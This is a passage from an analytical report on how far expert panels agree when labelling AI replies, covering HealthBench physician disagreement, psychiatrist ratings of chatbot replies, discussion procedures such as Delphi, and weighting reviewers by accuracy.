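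A scoring formula can do little for a note that few people rate. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published only 7.8 per cent of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9 per cent overall. After they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 per cent, so the problem was a lack of raters, not how the model treated their ratings. AI writers could worsen the shortage because they can produce notes much faster than volunteers can rate them.

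## How far expert panels agree

Community Notes relies on volunteers, so many notes never get enough ratings for a verdict. A developer who pays experts can make sure that every item gets enough ratings. The largest public test of whether trained people with a written rubric agree about most items comes from medicine.

### HealthBench

HealthBench is a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025 to test AI models on health questions. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Physicians wrote the criteria, each of which is worth between −10 and 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model checks which criteria a reply meets.

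OpenAI checked the grader by having physicians make the same kind of judgement. For each one, a physician read a conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, and recorded whether the reply met the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 judgements made by 186 physicians. These covered 29,511 items but only 34 criteria, and 94 per cent of the items had exactly two reviewers.

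The physicians split on 22.5 per cent of the items. That may sound like good agreement, but they said "met" 77 per cent of the time, so they would often have matched by chance. If every item had two reviewers, chance agreement would be 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.646, and kappa would be

(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36.

This figure is approximate because some items had three to five reviewers, and any split among them counted as a disagreement. Counting the pairs of physicians who disagreed instead gives a kappa of about 0.38. Agreement can also be this low outside AI grading. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which kappa for major depression was 0.28.

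The physicians also judged only whether a reply met a given criterion, which is a narrower task than judging the whole reply. They had no say in whether the criterion belonged in the rubric, so any disagreement about what a good reply needs would add to the 22.5 per cent.

OpenAI used macro F1 to measure how well its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians. For each answer ("met" or "not met"), F1 combines how often the physicians agreed when the grader gave that answer with how often the grader agreed when the physicians gave it. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation, so GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. When two reviewers say "met" equally often, macro F1 equals (1 + kappa)/2, so a kappa of 0.36 corresponds to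 a macro F1 of 0.68.

Agreement with individual physicians is a modest standard for a grader. If two physicians split on an item, the grader will match one of them whatever it answers, so disputed items cannot show whether it is right. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for agreed and disputed items.

OpenAI has since produced a successor, HealthBench Professional, with 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations between physicians and a model, according to *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on the benchmark. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases, according to a copy of the benchmark's abstract on the website Wizwand. This process should remove some mistakes, but the finished rubrics don't show how much the physicians disagreed before settling on them.

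Some outside evidence supports the validity of the new criteria. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, used an AI model and some manual verification to check all 1,135 criteria against clinical guidelines. It excluded 150 that were not clinical and found support in the guidelines for 89 per cent of the rest. The guidelines contradicted 28 criteria.

Physicians who wrote their own answers to the tasks scored only 43.7 per cent, even though they worked in their own specialties with web access and no time limit. OpenAI had favoured tasks that were difficult for its models, which may partly explain the low score. The score also suggests that the rubrics include many things that a competent specialist would leave out.

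### Strict and lenient physicians

Removing reviewers who are too harsh or too lenient would barely reduce disagreement on HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas modelled each judgement using which physician made it and which criterion it applied. The physician accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variance in the labels and the criterion for 15.8 per cent, which left 81.8 per cent unexplained.

The 81.8 per cent that Borgohain and Mariathas's model leaves unexplained includes real differences between replies that physicians agree about, because the model has no term for the reply. For example, one reply may tell a user with chest pain to go to hospital while another recommends rest. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore go too far in treating the whole unexplained part as noise in the physicians' judgements.

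The split rate gives a rough way to separate the two. Two yes-or-no answers that differ have a variance of 0.5, so a split rate of 22.5 per cent implies a variance within items of about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 62 per cent of it, including the 2.4 per cent due to strictness.

| Source of variation in the labels | Share |
|---|---|
| How strict the physician is overall | 2.4% |
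| How hard the criterion is to meet | 15.8% |
| Differences between replies that physicians agree on | about 22% |
| Disagreement for other reasons | about 60% |

Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, which lowered the split rate by 0.06 percentage points. Even correcting perfectly for every physician's strictness would lower it by only about 0.9 points, from 22.5 to 21.6 per cent. Strictness still matters when different people grade different systems, because a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would pass about 7 percentage points more replies.

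A physician can also be strict about one criterion and lenient about another, which an overall average hides. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this to their model, it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variance. That was about half of what had been attributed to the criterion, and more than three times the share due to overall strictness. To find reviewers with unusual standards, a developer should therefore compare them one criterion at a time.

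Deleting bad criteria would not reduce disagreement much either, because the criterion explains only 3.6 to 6.9 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagree about a reply, compared with 15.8 per cent of the variation in whether the reply passes. Split rates for the seven themes ranged from 19.2 per cent (expressing uncertainty) to 30.0 per cent (asking for more context). Criteria with value-laden wording produced slightly more splits, but the wording and length of the text together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation.

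### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The one cause that stood out was related to uncertainty in the users' prompts. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of these prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Some were ambiguous or left out relevant information, so a further question could have helped. Others raised questions that medicine has not settled.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Items | Physicians split |
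|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguity multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Physicians can agree that a good reply should say when the evidence on a treatment is mixed. But if a user doesn't mention their age or other illnesses, each physician has to imagine a patient, and they may imagine different ones.

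The result is an association, since nobody added the missing facts to the same prompts. Prompts with missing context may also differ in other ways, such as the criteria that apply to them. The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so most splits must have other causes.

A developer also cannot fill every gap in a prompt, because HealthBench tests, among other things, whether a model notices that it needs more information. It would be better to tell reviewers which facts are missing on purpose and what they should assume about the user.

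Borgohain and Mariathas also looked at whether physicians agreed more when they worked within their own specialty, and found no effect. The test was weak because the physicians' specialties were not known, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred each one from the items that the physician had graded most often. On average, only about 42 per cent of a physician's items belonged to the inferred specialty, and the test could easily have missed a real benefit of specialist knowledge.

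### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) studied a much smaller panel in more depth. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then independently rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They used five-point scales for eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

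The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every scale. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly a reply conveys the limits of an AI) to 0.30 for active listening. The ICC for the average of all three ranged from 0.22 to 0.56.

These figures may overstate how much the psychiatrists disagreed. On average, their ratings were only about half a point from the panel's mean. The ICC is also low when replies hardly differ in quality, which may be true of replies from four modern chatbots. But a low ICC is still a problem for a developer who wants to know which reply is better, because that requires reviewers who can detect those small differences.

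Jafari and colleagues say that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in their table, replies about hallucinations had a slightly higher average deviation (0.602 points) than those about suicide (0.598) or self-harm (0.566). Replies about ADHD had the lowest, at 0.461. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 points. Agreement was no better on the topics where mistakes would be most dangerous, though a developer would want it to be much better there.

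The most striking disagreement was about boundaries. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In an interview, C said that to earn a high mark, a reply had to remind users that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that A and C held incompatible values, which no rubric could reconcile. This seems too pessimistic about the labels. A developer could replace the boundaries scale with two yes-or-no criteria: "the reply states that it comes from an AI" and "the reply suggests professional help". A and C would probably agree on whether a reply met each criterion. They would still disagree about how much the AI reminder matters, but the developer could settle that once, openly, by choosing how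 many points it is worth.

Other differences between the psychiatrists would be harder to separate. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and generally passed replies that avoided it. Expert B thought a safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the user closed the chat and never tried again. Expert C put more weight on whether a reply suited the user's culture. These concerns are all reasonable, and a reply can satisfy one but not another.

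A panel of three is too small to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. All three trained in the United States, and the researchers chose them for their different specialties and approaches, which probably increased the disagreement. The differences between them are still real. One psychiatrist gave the same low mark to 92 per cent of replies and could explain why, so those ratings were not random.

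Jafari and colleagues' claim that C was the most demanding throughout is less secure. They base it partly on C's harm ratings, which were the highest and which they take to mean the most harmful, but elsewhere they say that 5 was the best rating on every scale. If that is correct, C found the replies less harmful than the other two did and was strict only about other qualities. This would fit the evidence from HealthBench that a reviewer's strictness depends on the criterion.

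### Panels that agreed better

Other panels have agreed far more, mostly on narrower questions. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency consultations and judged whether the chatbot had given in to the patient. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. One question was whether the reply failed to suggest professional help.

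In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained reviewers examined 60 replies to people in distress. They looked for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of events or judgement of other people). For *DistressBench* (2026), three licensed clinicians applied yes-or-no criteria to crisis support. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians judged whether replies were appropriate when important information was missing.

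| Source | What reviewers judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *SycoEval-EM* | Whether the chatbot gave in | 0.94 |
| Reese and colleagues | Seven questions about psychosis replies | 0.80 |
| Chi and colleagues | Soothing | 0.80 |
| Chi and colleagues | Reframing | 0.69 |
| *DistressBench* | Crisis-support criteria | 0.64 |
| Presacan and colleagues | Whether notes support a diagnosis | 0.59 |
| *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* | Whether replies were appropriate | 0.47 |
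| Chi and colleagues | Endorsing | 0.40 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | HealthBench criteria | about 0.36 |

Reviewers tended to agree most when they could point to something in the reply, and less when they had to decide whether the reply was good enough. The comparison is rough, because kappa depends on how common each answer is and Chi and colleagues used a weighted version.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* partly attributes its kappa of 0.47 to lopsided answers. That is unlikely, because lopsided answers would have pushed AC1 well above kappa, and AC1 was only 0.50. The two clinicians did disagree, as we would expect from the HealthBench result on missing context.

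The trained reviewers in Chi and colleagues' study found endorsing the hardest quality to judge. It may also matter most for safety, because a reply that endorses a distressed person's account can reinforce it when it is mistaken. Training still helped a great deal. The ICC for single untrained reviewers was 0.08, and the untrained reviewers' majority vote missed 12 of the 30 instances that both trained reviewers had found.

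Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing who stays on the panel. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) trained seven reviewers, compared them with a reference panel of three experts and kept six. Those six agreed with one another on 75.6 per cent of judgements. Dropping the reviewer who disagrees most with the others usually raises agreement, even if that reviewer was right.

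High agreement can also hide a dispute. Reese and colleagues' reviewers had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, and they answered questions that the clinicians had helped to write. Under one question, challenging the user's delusion counted against a reply. In the same period, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave an example of an improved reply to a user who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts. The reply says that no aircraft or outside force can do this. Under the rubric, Reese and colleagues' reviewers would have had to mark it down, and would probably have agreed in doing so, even though clinicians can differ on whether to challenge a delusion.

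### OpenAI's clinicians

OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians on how its models handle conversations about serious mental health symptoms, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them graded over 1,800 replies from such conversations. They agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable, a level of agreement OpenAI calls fair.

These percentages are not corrected for chance, and OpenAI does not report the overall share of undesirable replies, which the correction requires. If half the replies were undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, which would put OpenAI's clinicians in the lower part of the table above. If a fifth were, kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28, lower than for every panel in the table.

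The clinicians also found that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. Their disagreement does not necessarily undermine this result, because random rating errors affect both models' results and tend to make the difference look smaller. Differences in standards are more worrying, because a panel with other views about what is desirable might have measured a different improvement, or none.

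### Texts that divide AI models

If developers could predict which items will divide experts, they could send those items to more people. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disputed items from the text, with little success. Their best model scored 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Disagreement between AI models may be a better guide. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models the same written instructions for classifying political texts. For each of two topics, climate change as a security issue and fiscal policy, they selected the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Five specialists with PhDs then classified the texts independently, two for climate change and three for fiscal policy.

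| Agreement within each group | Texts where AI models agreed | Texts where AI models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| PhD students | 93% | 60% |
| AI models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |

Chance agreement would be about 50 per cent, so 60 per cent is a weak result for specialists. The crowdworkers agreed no less often on the difficult texts than on the easy ones, probably because their agreement on the easy ones was already low.

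The study used only 20 texts of each kind, chosen from the extremes, and none were medical. The gap between 93 and 60 per cent would be smaller for more typical texts. Models can also make the same mistake, since they learn from similar training data. But running several models is cheap, and their disagreement can be used as a warning without trusting their answers. Borgohain and Mariathas did not try this on HealthBench, which would be an obvious next test.

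### Which disagreement can be removed

Unclear instructions are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one task's instructions with clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases, alpha among three human reviewers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The reviewers were the researchers, and they classified the same texts both times, so agreement might improve less among other people. Rules can also increase agreement but make labels less valid, for example if everyone has to answer "no" when in doubt.

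Asking experts for finer distinctions than the label needs also causes avoidable disagreement. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate answers to clinical questions, found that separating "agree" from "partially agree" made ratings more variable without adding anything useful. The two psychiatrists in Presacan and colleagues' study agreed on the exact diagnosis in 79.9 per cent of cases and on the broad group of disorders in 89.5 per cent. Merging categories makes sense only if the difference between them doesn't matter, and a test of whether a model can tell two related disorders apart needs the exact diagnosis.

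Developers can reduce the effect of individual inconsistency by averaging several people's judgements, though they cannot prevent it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. No physician in the HealthBench test judged the same item twice, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement in that test came from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. If one physician's reliability is 0.36, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.74 for the average of five physicians' judgements.

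That calculation assumes that the next five physicians would come from the same pool and work in the same way. A second panel may not reproduce the first panel's scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a new human panel scored 30 cases that an expert panel had already scored. Rank correlations and weighted kappas between the two panels ranged from only 0.11 to 0.41 across the measures.

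Better instructions, fuller information and repeated ratings will not remove differences of principle. When experts differ in this way, their average rating depends on who was on the panel. Expert A's mean rating for boundaries was 3.8 and Expert C's was 2.1, so replacing either with someone who shared the other's view would shift the panel's average by more than half a point. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start and keeping the ratings separate by approach. A developer can then see which replies are acceptable under every approach and which are acceptable under only some.

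The 3-to-2 split over whether a reply should ask about other medicines could have several causes. C may have thought that "ask" meant taking a full medical history, in which case a clearer statement might change C's vote. D may have assumed that the user was young and healthy, and would vote differently after learning that the user was 80. E may have been in a hurry. But if all three think that a chatbot should not question people about their health, a second vote will split the same way, and the developer will have to decide whose view the label should follow.

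## Discussion before the final score

C, D and E might change their votes if somebody pointed out what they had missed, and letting the five reviewers talk is the obvious way to find out. Polis participants cannot reply to each other. Expert panels often allow discussion, but they run it in several different ways, which leave different records and can lead to different labels.

### Four procedures

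In adjudication, reviewers judge each item independently, and a senior reviewer decides the items they disagree on. The developer should keep the original votes, the senior reviewer's decision and the reason for it. Only the senior reviewer does extra work, but the label of every disputed item is then one person's opinion. If all the reviewers make the same mistake, it also stays in the data, because the senior reviewer sees only disputed items.

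In discussion and re-rating, reviewers judge the items alone, discuss the ones they disagreed on, and then judge those again alone. Nobody has to change their mind. The developer applies the aggregation rule to the second round of votes.

In a consensus procedure, the group has to agree on one answer. *Street Review* (2025), a project that trained an AI model to score street scenes in Montréal, used this procedure. Twelve residents individually rated 120 images for accessibility, practicality, aesthetics and inclusivity on four-point scales. They then discussed their reasons in groups, agreed on a shared rating for each image, and chose the most and least inclusive images. Each session took about three hours. A shared rating doesn't record disagreement, so the developer has to keep the individual ratings to know who changed their answer to reach agreement.

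The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with anonymous feedback. Reviewers send their judgements to a coordinator, usually with reasons. The coordinator sends back an anonymous summary, such as the median, the spread and the reasons. Reviewers then judge again, and the process repeats until the answers settle or a fixed number of rounds is complete. The coordinator keeps the judgements and comments from every round. Anonymity is meant to stop reviewers from deferring to whoever is most senior or talks the most.

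The RAND/UCLA method adapts Delphi for medical panels that decide when a treatment is appropriate. The panellists, typically nine, read a review of the evidence at home and rate each clinical scenario from 1 to 9. They then meet with a moderator, and each gets a sheet showing their own ratings and the anonymous spread of everyone's ratings. After the discussion they rate the scenarios again, alone, and the organisers record the median and whether the panel still disagrees.

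To see how much the procedure can matter, suppose the user in the five-reviewer example asked about ibuprofen and mentioned a heart condition, which reviewers C and E overlooked. The table shows one way each procedure might go.

| Procedure | What happens | Agree–disagree | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | The first votes stand | 2–3 | Disagree |
| Adjudication | The senior reviewer overlooks the heart condition too | Not applicable | Disagree |
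| Discussion and re-rating | A mentions the heart condition, and C and E change their votes | 4–1 | Agree |
| Consensus | The same happens, and D gives way to end the meeting | One shared answer | Agree |
| Delphi without reasons | B sees that most people disagree, and switches | 1–4 | Disagree |

### Missed facts and shared errors

The argument for discussion is that people often disagree because one of them has noticed something the others missed. If one reviewer in five spots that a reply gives a dose in the wrong unit, a majority vote discards that observation. In a discussion, the other four can look at the reply again and see that the reviewer is right. Discussion also reveals when people have read an instruction in different ways, which is hard to tell from their votes.

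The objection to discussion is that it can spread errors as easily as correct answers, and that reviewers who have talked no longer judge independently. Suppose five reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Their majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, and any two of them agree on 58 per cent of items. If they all adopt the opinion of whoever speaks first, agreement rises to 100 per cent, but accuracy falls to 70 per cent. This assumes the first speaker is no more accurate than the others, so discussion could still help if people mostly follow those who are right.

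Experiments on estimation have found both effects. In a 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students estimated facts about Switzerland five times, and some of them saw other people's estimates between rounds. Those students' answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. The experiment was much like a Delphi procedure that gives feedback without reasons, so we cannot tell from it how well Delphi works when people explain their answers.

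Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2018. They asked a live audience of over 5,000 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The groups worked separately, so an error in one could not spread to the others. This suggests a developer with twenty reviewers should split them into four groups of five rather than hold one large discussion.

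*DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026) studied group discussion of chess puzzles, for which a chess engine can grade every answer. Participants chose one of five moves alone, discussed the puzzle by text chat in small groups, and then chose again alone. The engine's best move scored 1, its second choice 1/2, its third 1/3 and so on. Over 321 discussions, the average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552. Scores rose in 157 discussions, fell in 114 and stayed the same in 50.

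In 52 discussions, a best move that only a minority had chosen became the group's most common answer. In another 11, the group settled on a best move that nobody had chosen at first. But in 60 discussions, at least one person started with the best move and the group moved away from it. Discussion still helped on average, partly because groups gained 0.411 points when they adopted a minority's best move and lost only 0.174 when they abandoned the best move.

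Growing agreement was a poor sign that a group's score had improved. Scores rose in 143 of the discussions that brought more members to the same answer, and fell in 102. Groups tended to gain more when their members' initial scores varied more, but differences in their initial choice of moves made no detectable difference on their own. This is consistent with discussion spreading knowledge that someone in the group already has. People who disagreed with the most talkative member were also more likely to switch when that member had the best answer or gave more reasons.

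Everyone in the experiment took part in a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the puzzle a second time. A chess player can often show why a move fails by playing out the next few moves, but a reviewer who thinks a reply is too cold has no comparable proof.

### Two experts who talked it over

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used discussion to correct existing labels in four datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two of the paper's authors, both experts, judged 222 items separately and then discussed their disagreements. Agreement rose from 75.7 to 93.2 per cent, and kappa from 0.486 to 0.851.

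Of the labels that changed, 69.3 per cent went from "consistent" to "inconsistent". Nahum and colleagues think this is because contradictions are hard to find, so one expert had often caught a contradiction that the other had missed. The datasets contain errors that are easy to miss. In one item originally labelled consistent, a rewritten sentence had turned a man's twin into his "twin father".

This explanation is plausible and would be the best case, but the figure alone does not establish it. The changes would also lean one way if the stricter expert was more persuasive, or if the two had begun failing any item they were unsure about. To find out, the developer could ask for the exact words that conflict and show them to someone who was not in the discussion.

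Judging by the percentages, the experts still disagreed on about 15 items after discussion, down from 54 before it. That seems more than the "very small number" of unresolved cases mentioned in the paper.

The way Nahum and colleagues chose items for review also affected the results. The experts saw only items on which a combination of two AI models, GPT-4 and PaLM2, disagreed with the original label. Any correction therefore moved a label towards the models' answer, while errors that the models shared with the original labels remained. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83 on the corrected labels, but some of that rise came from how the items were selected. Panels that discuss only their disputed items similarly miss errors that their members share, and adding a random sample of the agreed items would help to reveal them.

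### Measuring agreement on new items

The two experts reached a kappa of 0.851 after telling each other their answers, so the figure does not show that they would agree as well on the next 222 items. Two people who remember and repeat a joint decision will match perfectly, even if they would judge a new item differently. Under a consensus procedure the figure is even less informative, because the rules require everyone to give the same answer.

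Showing reviewers a reference answer causes the same problem. If two people see an AI model's suggested label before they answer, they may agree only because both accepted it. Their agreement then partly measures how persuasive the suggestion was, so it is not evidence that they would have agreed independently.

The remedy is to measure agreement on items that the reviewers have not discussed. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *FACTPICO* with two senior medical students. The students rated, from 1 to 4, how accurately each AI-written summary of a clinical trial described the patients, the treatment, what it was compared with, and the outcomes measured.

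The students' agreement on the first 30 summaries was low, so the researchers clarified the instructions. The students then separately re-rated those summaries and rated 30 more. They still disagreed substantially about patients and outcomes, so the researchers had them discuss the worst disagreements and agree on how to rate them. Finally, each student worked alone to review their earlier ratings and rate 15 new summaries.

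| What the students rated | Kappa, all 75 summaries | Kappa, 15 new summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Treatment | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Comparison | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Outcomes | 0.56 | 0.60 |

These are values of Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from the number of categories alone. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the discussion was effective. The figures for the new summaries are better evidence of this than agreement on discussed items would be, but they do not show that discussion caused the improvement. The students had also received clearer instructions and more practice, and the last 15 summaries may have been easier.

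There were also only 15 items. With four categories, one extra match raises this kappa by about 0.09, so the differences for patients and outcomes amount to about one summary or less. Only the difference for treatment amounts to more than two summaries.

A better test would go like this:

1. Divide the items at random into two sets, so that neither is likely to be much harder.
2. Have every reviewer rate the first set alone, and calculate agreement.
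3. Let the reviewers discuss their disagreements, and write down any rule they adopt.
4. Have every reviewer rate the second set alone, without seeing anyone else's answers, and calculate agreement again.

The result from step 4 is the one to report if reviewers will go on to label the remaining items alone. The developer can separate the effect of discussion from that of practice by having a comparison group reread its answers instead of discussing them. Gold questions in both sets would show whether reviewers had become more accurate or had only learned to make the same mistakes.

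If groups will produce the labels by consensus, the developer needs a different test. It should give the same items to a second group that has had no contact with the first, and compare the two groups' answers. Five people who agreed on an answer together count as one judgement in this test.

### Unclear items and divided reviewers

Meetings are expensive, and some disagreements would disappear if reviewers had more information. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) proposes a way to identify these disagreements. Each reviewer marks the range of scores they would accept instead of giving one score. Wide ranges mean reviewers find the item ambiguous, so the developer adds context. Narrow ranges in different places mean reviewers are sure of their answers but disagree, so a group discusses the item and writes a guideline for similar cases.

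The ambiguity score is the average width of the reviewers' ranges. The disagreement score is the overlap expected by chance minus the share of one reviewer's range that overlaps another's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap expected by chance is the width of the other reviewer's range. If A accepts 0.7 to 0.9 and C accepts 0.2 to 0.4, ambiguity is 0.2 and disagreement is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, so they need a discussion. If both accept 0.2 to 0.8, ambiguity is 0.6 and disagreement is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so they need more information.

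Chen and Zhang tried this on two tasks, judging how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. For context, they added example sentences to the word pairs and showed the post each comment replied to. One group discussed items and wrote guidelines, and a different group later used them, so any improvement had to come from the guidelines and not from remembered answers.

| Change among the most affected items | Word similarity | Toxicity |
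|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, after adding context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement, after adding guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |

The table covers the top tenth of items on each measure, only five per task. Items chosen for extreme scores also tend to be less extreme when measured again. However, neither remedy significantly reduced the problem the other was meant to treat, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result.

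The guidelines had no significant effect on disagreement across all 50 items in each task. Chen and Zhang then simulated giving each remedy only to the items that seemed to need it. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell, but not significantly, which is unsurprising because at least 80 per cent of the items received no remedy. The method looks promising for the hardest items, but the case for using it across a whole dataset is still weak.

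The guidelines show how discussion can make people more consistent without making their labels more valid. One guideline said that antonyms, such as "light" and "dark", are similar. If everyone follows that rule, they will agree more about antonyms, but whether the labels are better depends on what the developer means by similarity. The guidelines also significantly increased ambiguity on the word pairs that had divided people most. Chen and Zhang suggest that this happened because the rules gave people more to consider.

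### When to leave a disagreement on record

Some disagreements remain after discussion. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), Mushkani reports that structured discussion among Montréal residents brought their ratings of streets closer together on some criteria but not all. Agreement was generally higher on some qualities visible in the images than on social qualities such as inclusivity. Unlike the width of a pavement, a particular person's feeling of being welcome on a street is not visible in a photograph.

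Mushkani (2026) adds in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* that the groups' shared scores were not simply averages of individual scores. During discussion, people sometimes reinterpreted a criterion or noticed different features of a street. A developer therefore shouldn't mix individual and group ratings in one dataset as though they measured the same thing.

A shared score can also hide who disagreed. In *Street Review*, older men, young women and people with impaired mobility tended to rate streets as less inclusive than young men did. If a group settles on a middle score, a city using it would not know that the street works badly for wheelchair users. Mushkani recommends combining ratings only where agreement is high and people have negotiated a common standard, and otherwise keeping the results separate, with the reasons for the disagreement attached.

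The RAND/UCLA method has a more mechanical rule. A median of 7 to 9 normally means that a treatment is appropriate, but not if the panel is split. On a panel of nine, a split commonly means at least three ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9. Ratings of 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 have a median of 7, but the recorded result is "uncertain". AI developers could easily copy this rule to stop a narrow majority from looking like a settled medical opinion.

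If reviewers have the same information and understand the question in the same way but still disagree about a fact, the developer should look for outside evidence and mark the label as uncertain until it finds some. If they disagree about values, or if professional standards allow more than one answer, the developer should record the split. The psychiatrists wanted different things from a chatbot's reply, and forcing them to agree would only have hidden the conflict.

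Sometimes a developer needs a single answer even though the reviewers still disagree, for example to decide whether a model may give a certain kind of advice. Somebody then has to choose, and the record should include who chose, why, and the votes from before and after the discussion. If D still objects after hearing about the user's heart condition, the label can be "agree", with a note that one reviewer in five thinks a chatbot should not question people about their health.

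## Weighting reviewers by measured accuracy

A developer can also leave the votes unchanged but give some more weight than others. In the five-reviewer example, A answered 90 per cent of the gold questions correctly and B 80 per cent, while C, D and E each answered only 60 per cent correctly. A and B's two votes for "agree" may therefore be better evidence than the other three votes for "disagree".

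### The best weights for a yes-or-no question

Reviewer A votes "agree" with probability 0.9 when that is the right answer and 0.1 when it is wrong, so the vote is nine times as likely if "agree" is right. For a reviewer who gives the right answer with probability p, this ratio is p/(1 − p), which is 4 for B and 1.5 for C, D and E.

If reviewers make their mistakes independently, the ratios multiply, and votes for "disagree" pull the other way. If both answers were equally likely before anyone voted, the odds in favour of "agree" are

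(9 × 4) / 1.5³ = 10.7 to 1.

That is a probability of 91 per cent, so the label changes from "disagree" to "agree". Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives an ordinary weighted vote, with weights

wᵢ = ln[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)].

Under these assumptions, no other weights make the label more likely to be right. A's weight is 2.20, B's is 1.39, and C, D and E have 0.41 each. "Agree" gets 3.58 of the total 4.80, and the effective panel size is about 3.2. A reviewer who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the opposite label, although it would be wiser to check whether they misread the instructions.

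Over many such questions, this panel's majority would be right 84.7 per cent of the time, worse than A alone. The weighted vote would be right 90.6 per cent, barely better than A alone. Nearly all the benefit of weighting comes from preventing weaker reviewers from outvoting A.

### What the weights assume

The formula works only for questions with a right answer, so p, the reviewer's accuracy, has no meaning on a question of values. For the statement about other medicines, "accuracy" has to mean voting for the answer that informed practitioners would defend, and the gold questions have to test that.

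It also assumes that both answers were equally likely beforehand. If "agree" is correct for only one in ten statements of this kind, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the votes raise them only to 1.2 to 1. Each reviewer must also be equally accurate on both kinds of statement. Suppose A votes "agree" on 98 per cent of the statements where that is correct, but also on 18 per cent of those where it is wrong. A is still right 90 per cent of the time if the two kinds are equally common, but A's "agree" vote now multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.18 = 5.4 instead of 9.

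Independence is the hardest assumption to check. A and B may have trained at the same hospital or looked up the same website. In every row of the table below, A is right 90 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, but they make more of their mistakes together from one row to the next.

| A and B both wrong | Odds from their two votes | Odds for "agree" after all five votes | Probability of "agree" |
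|---|---|---|---|
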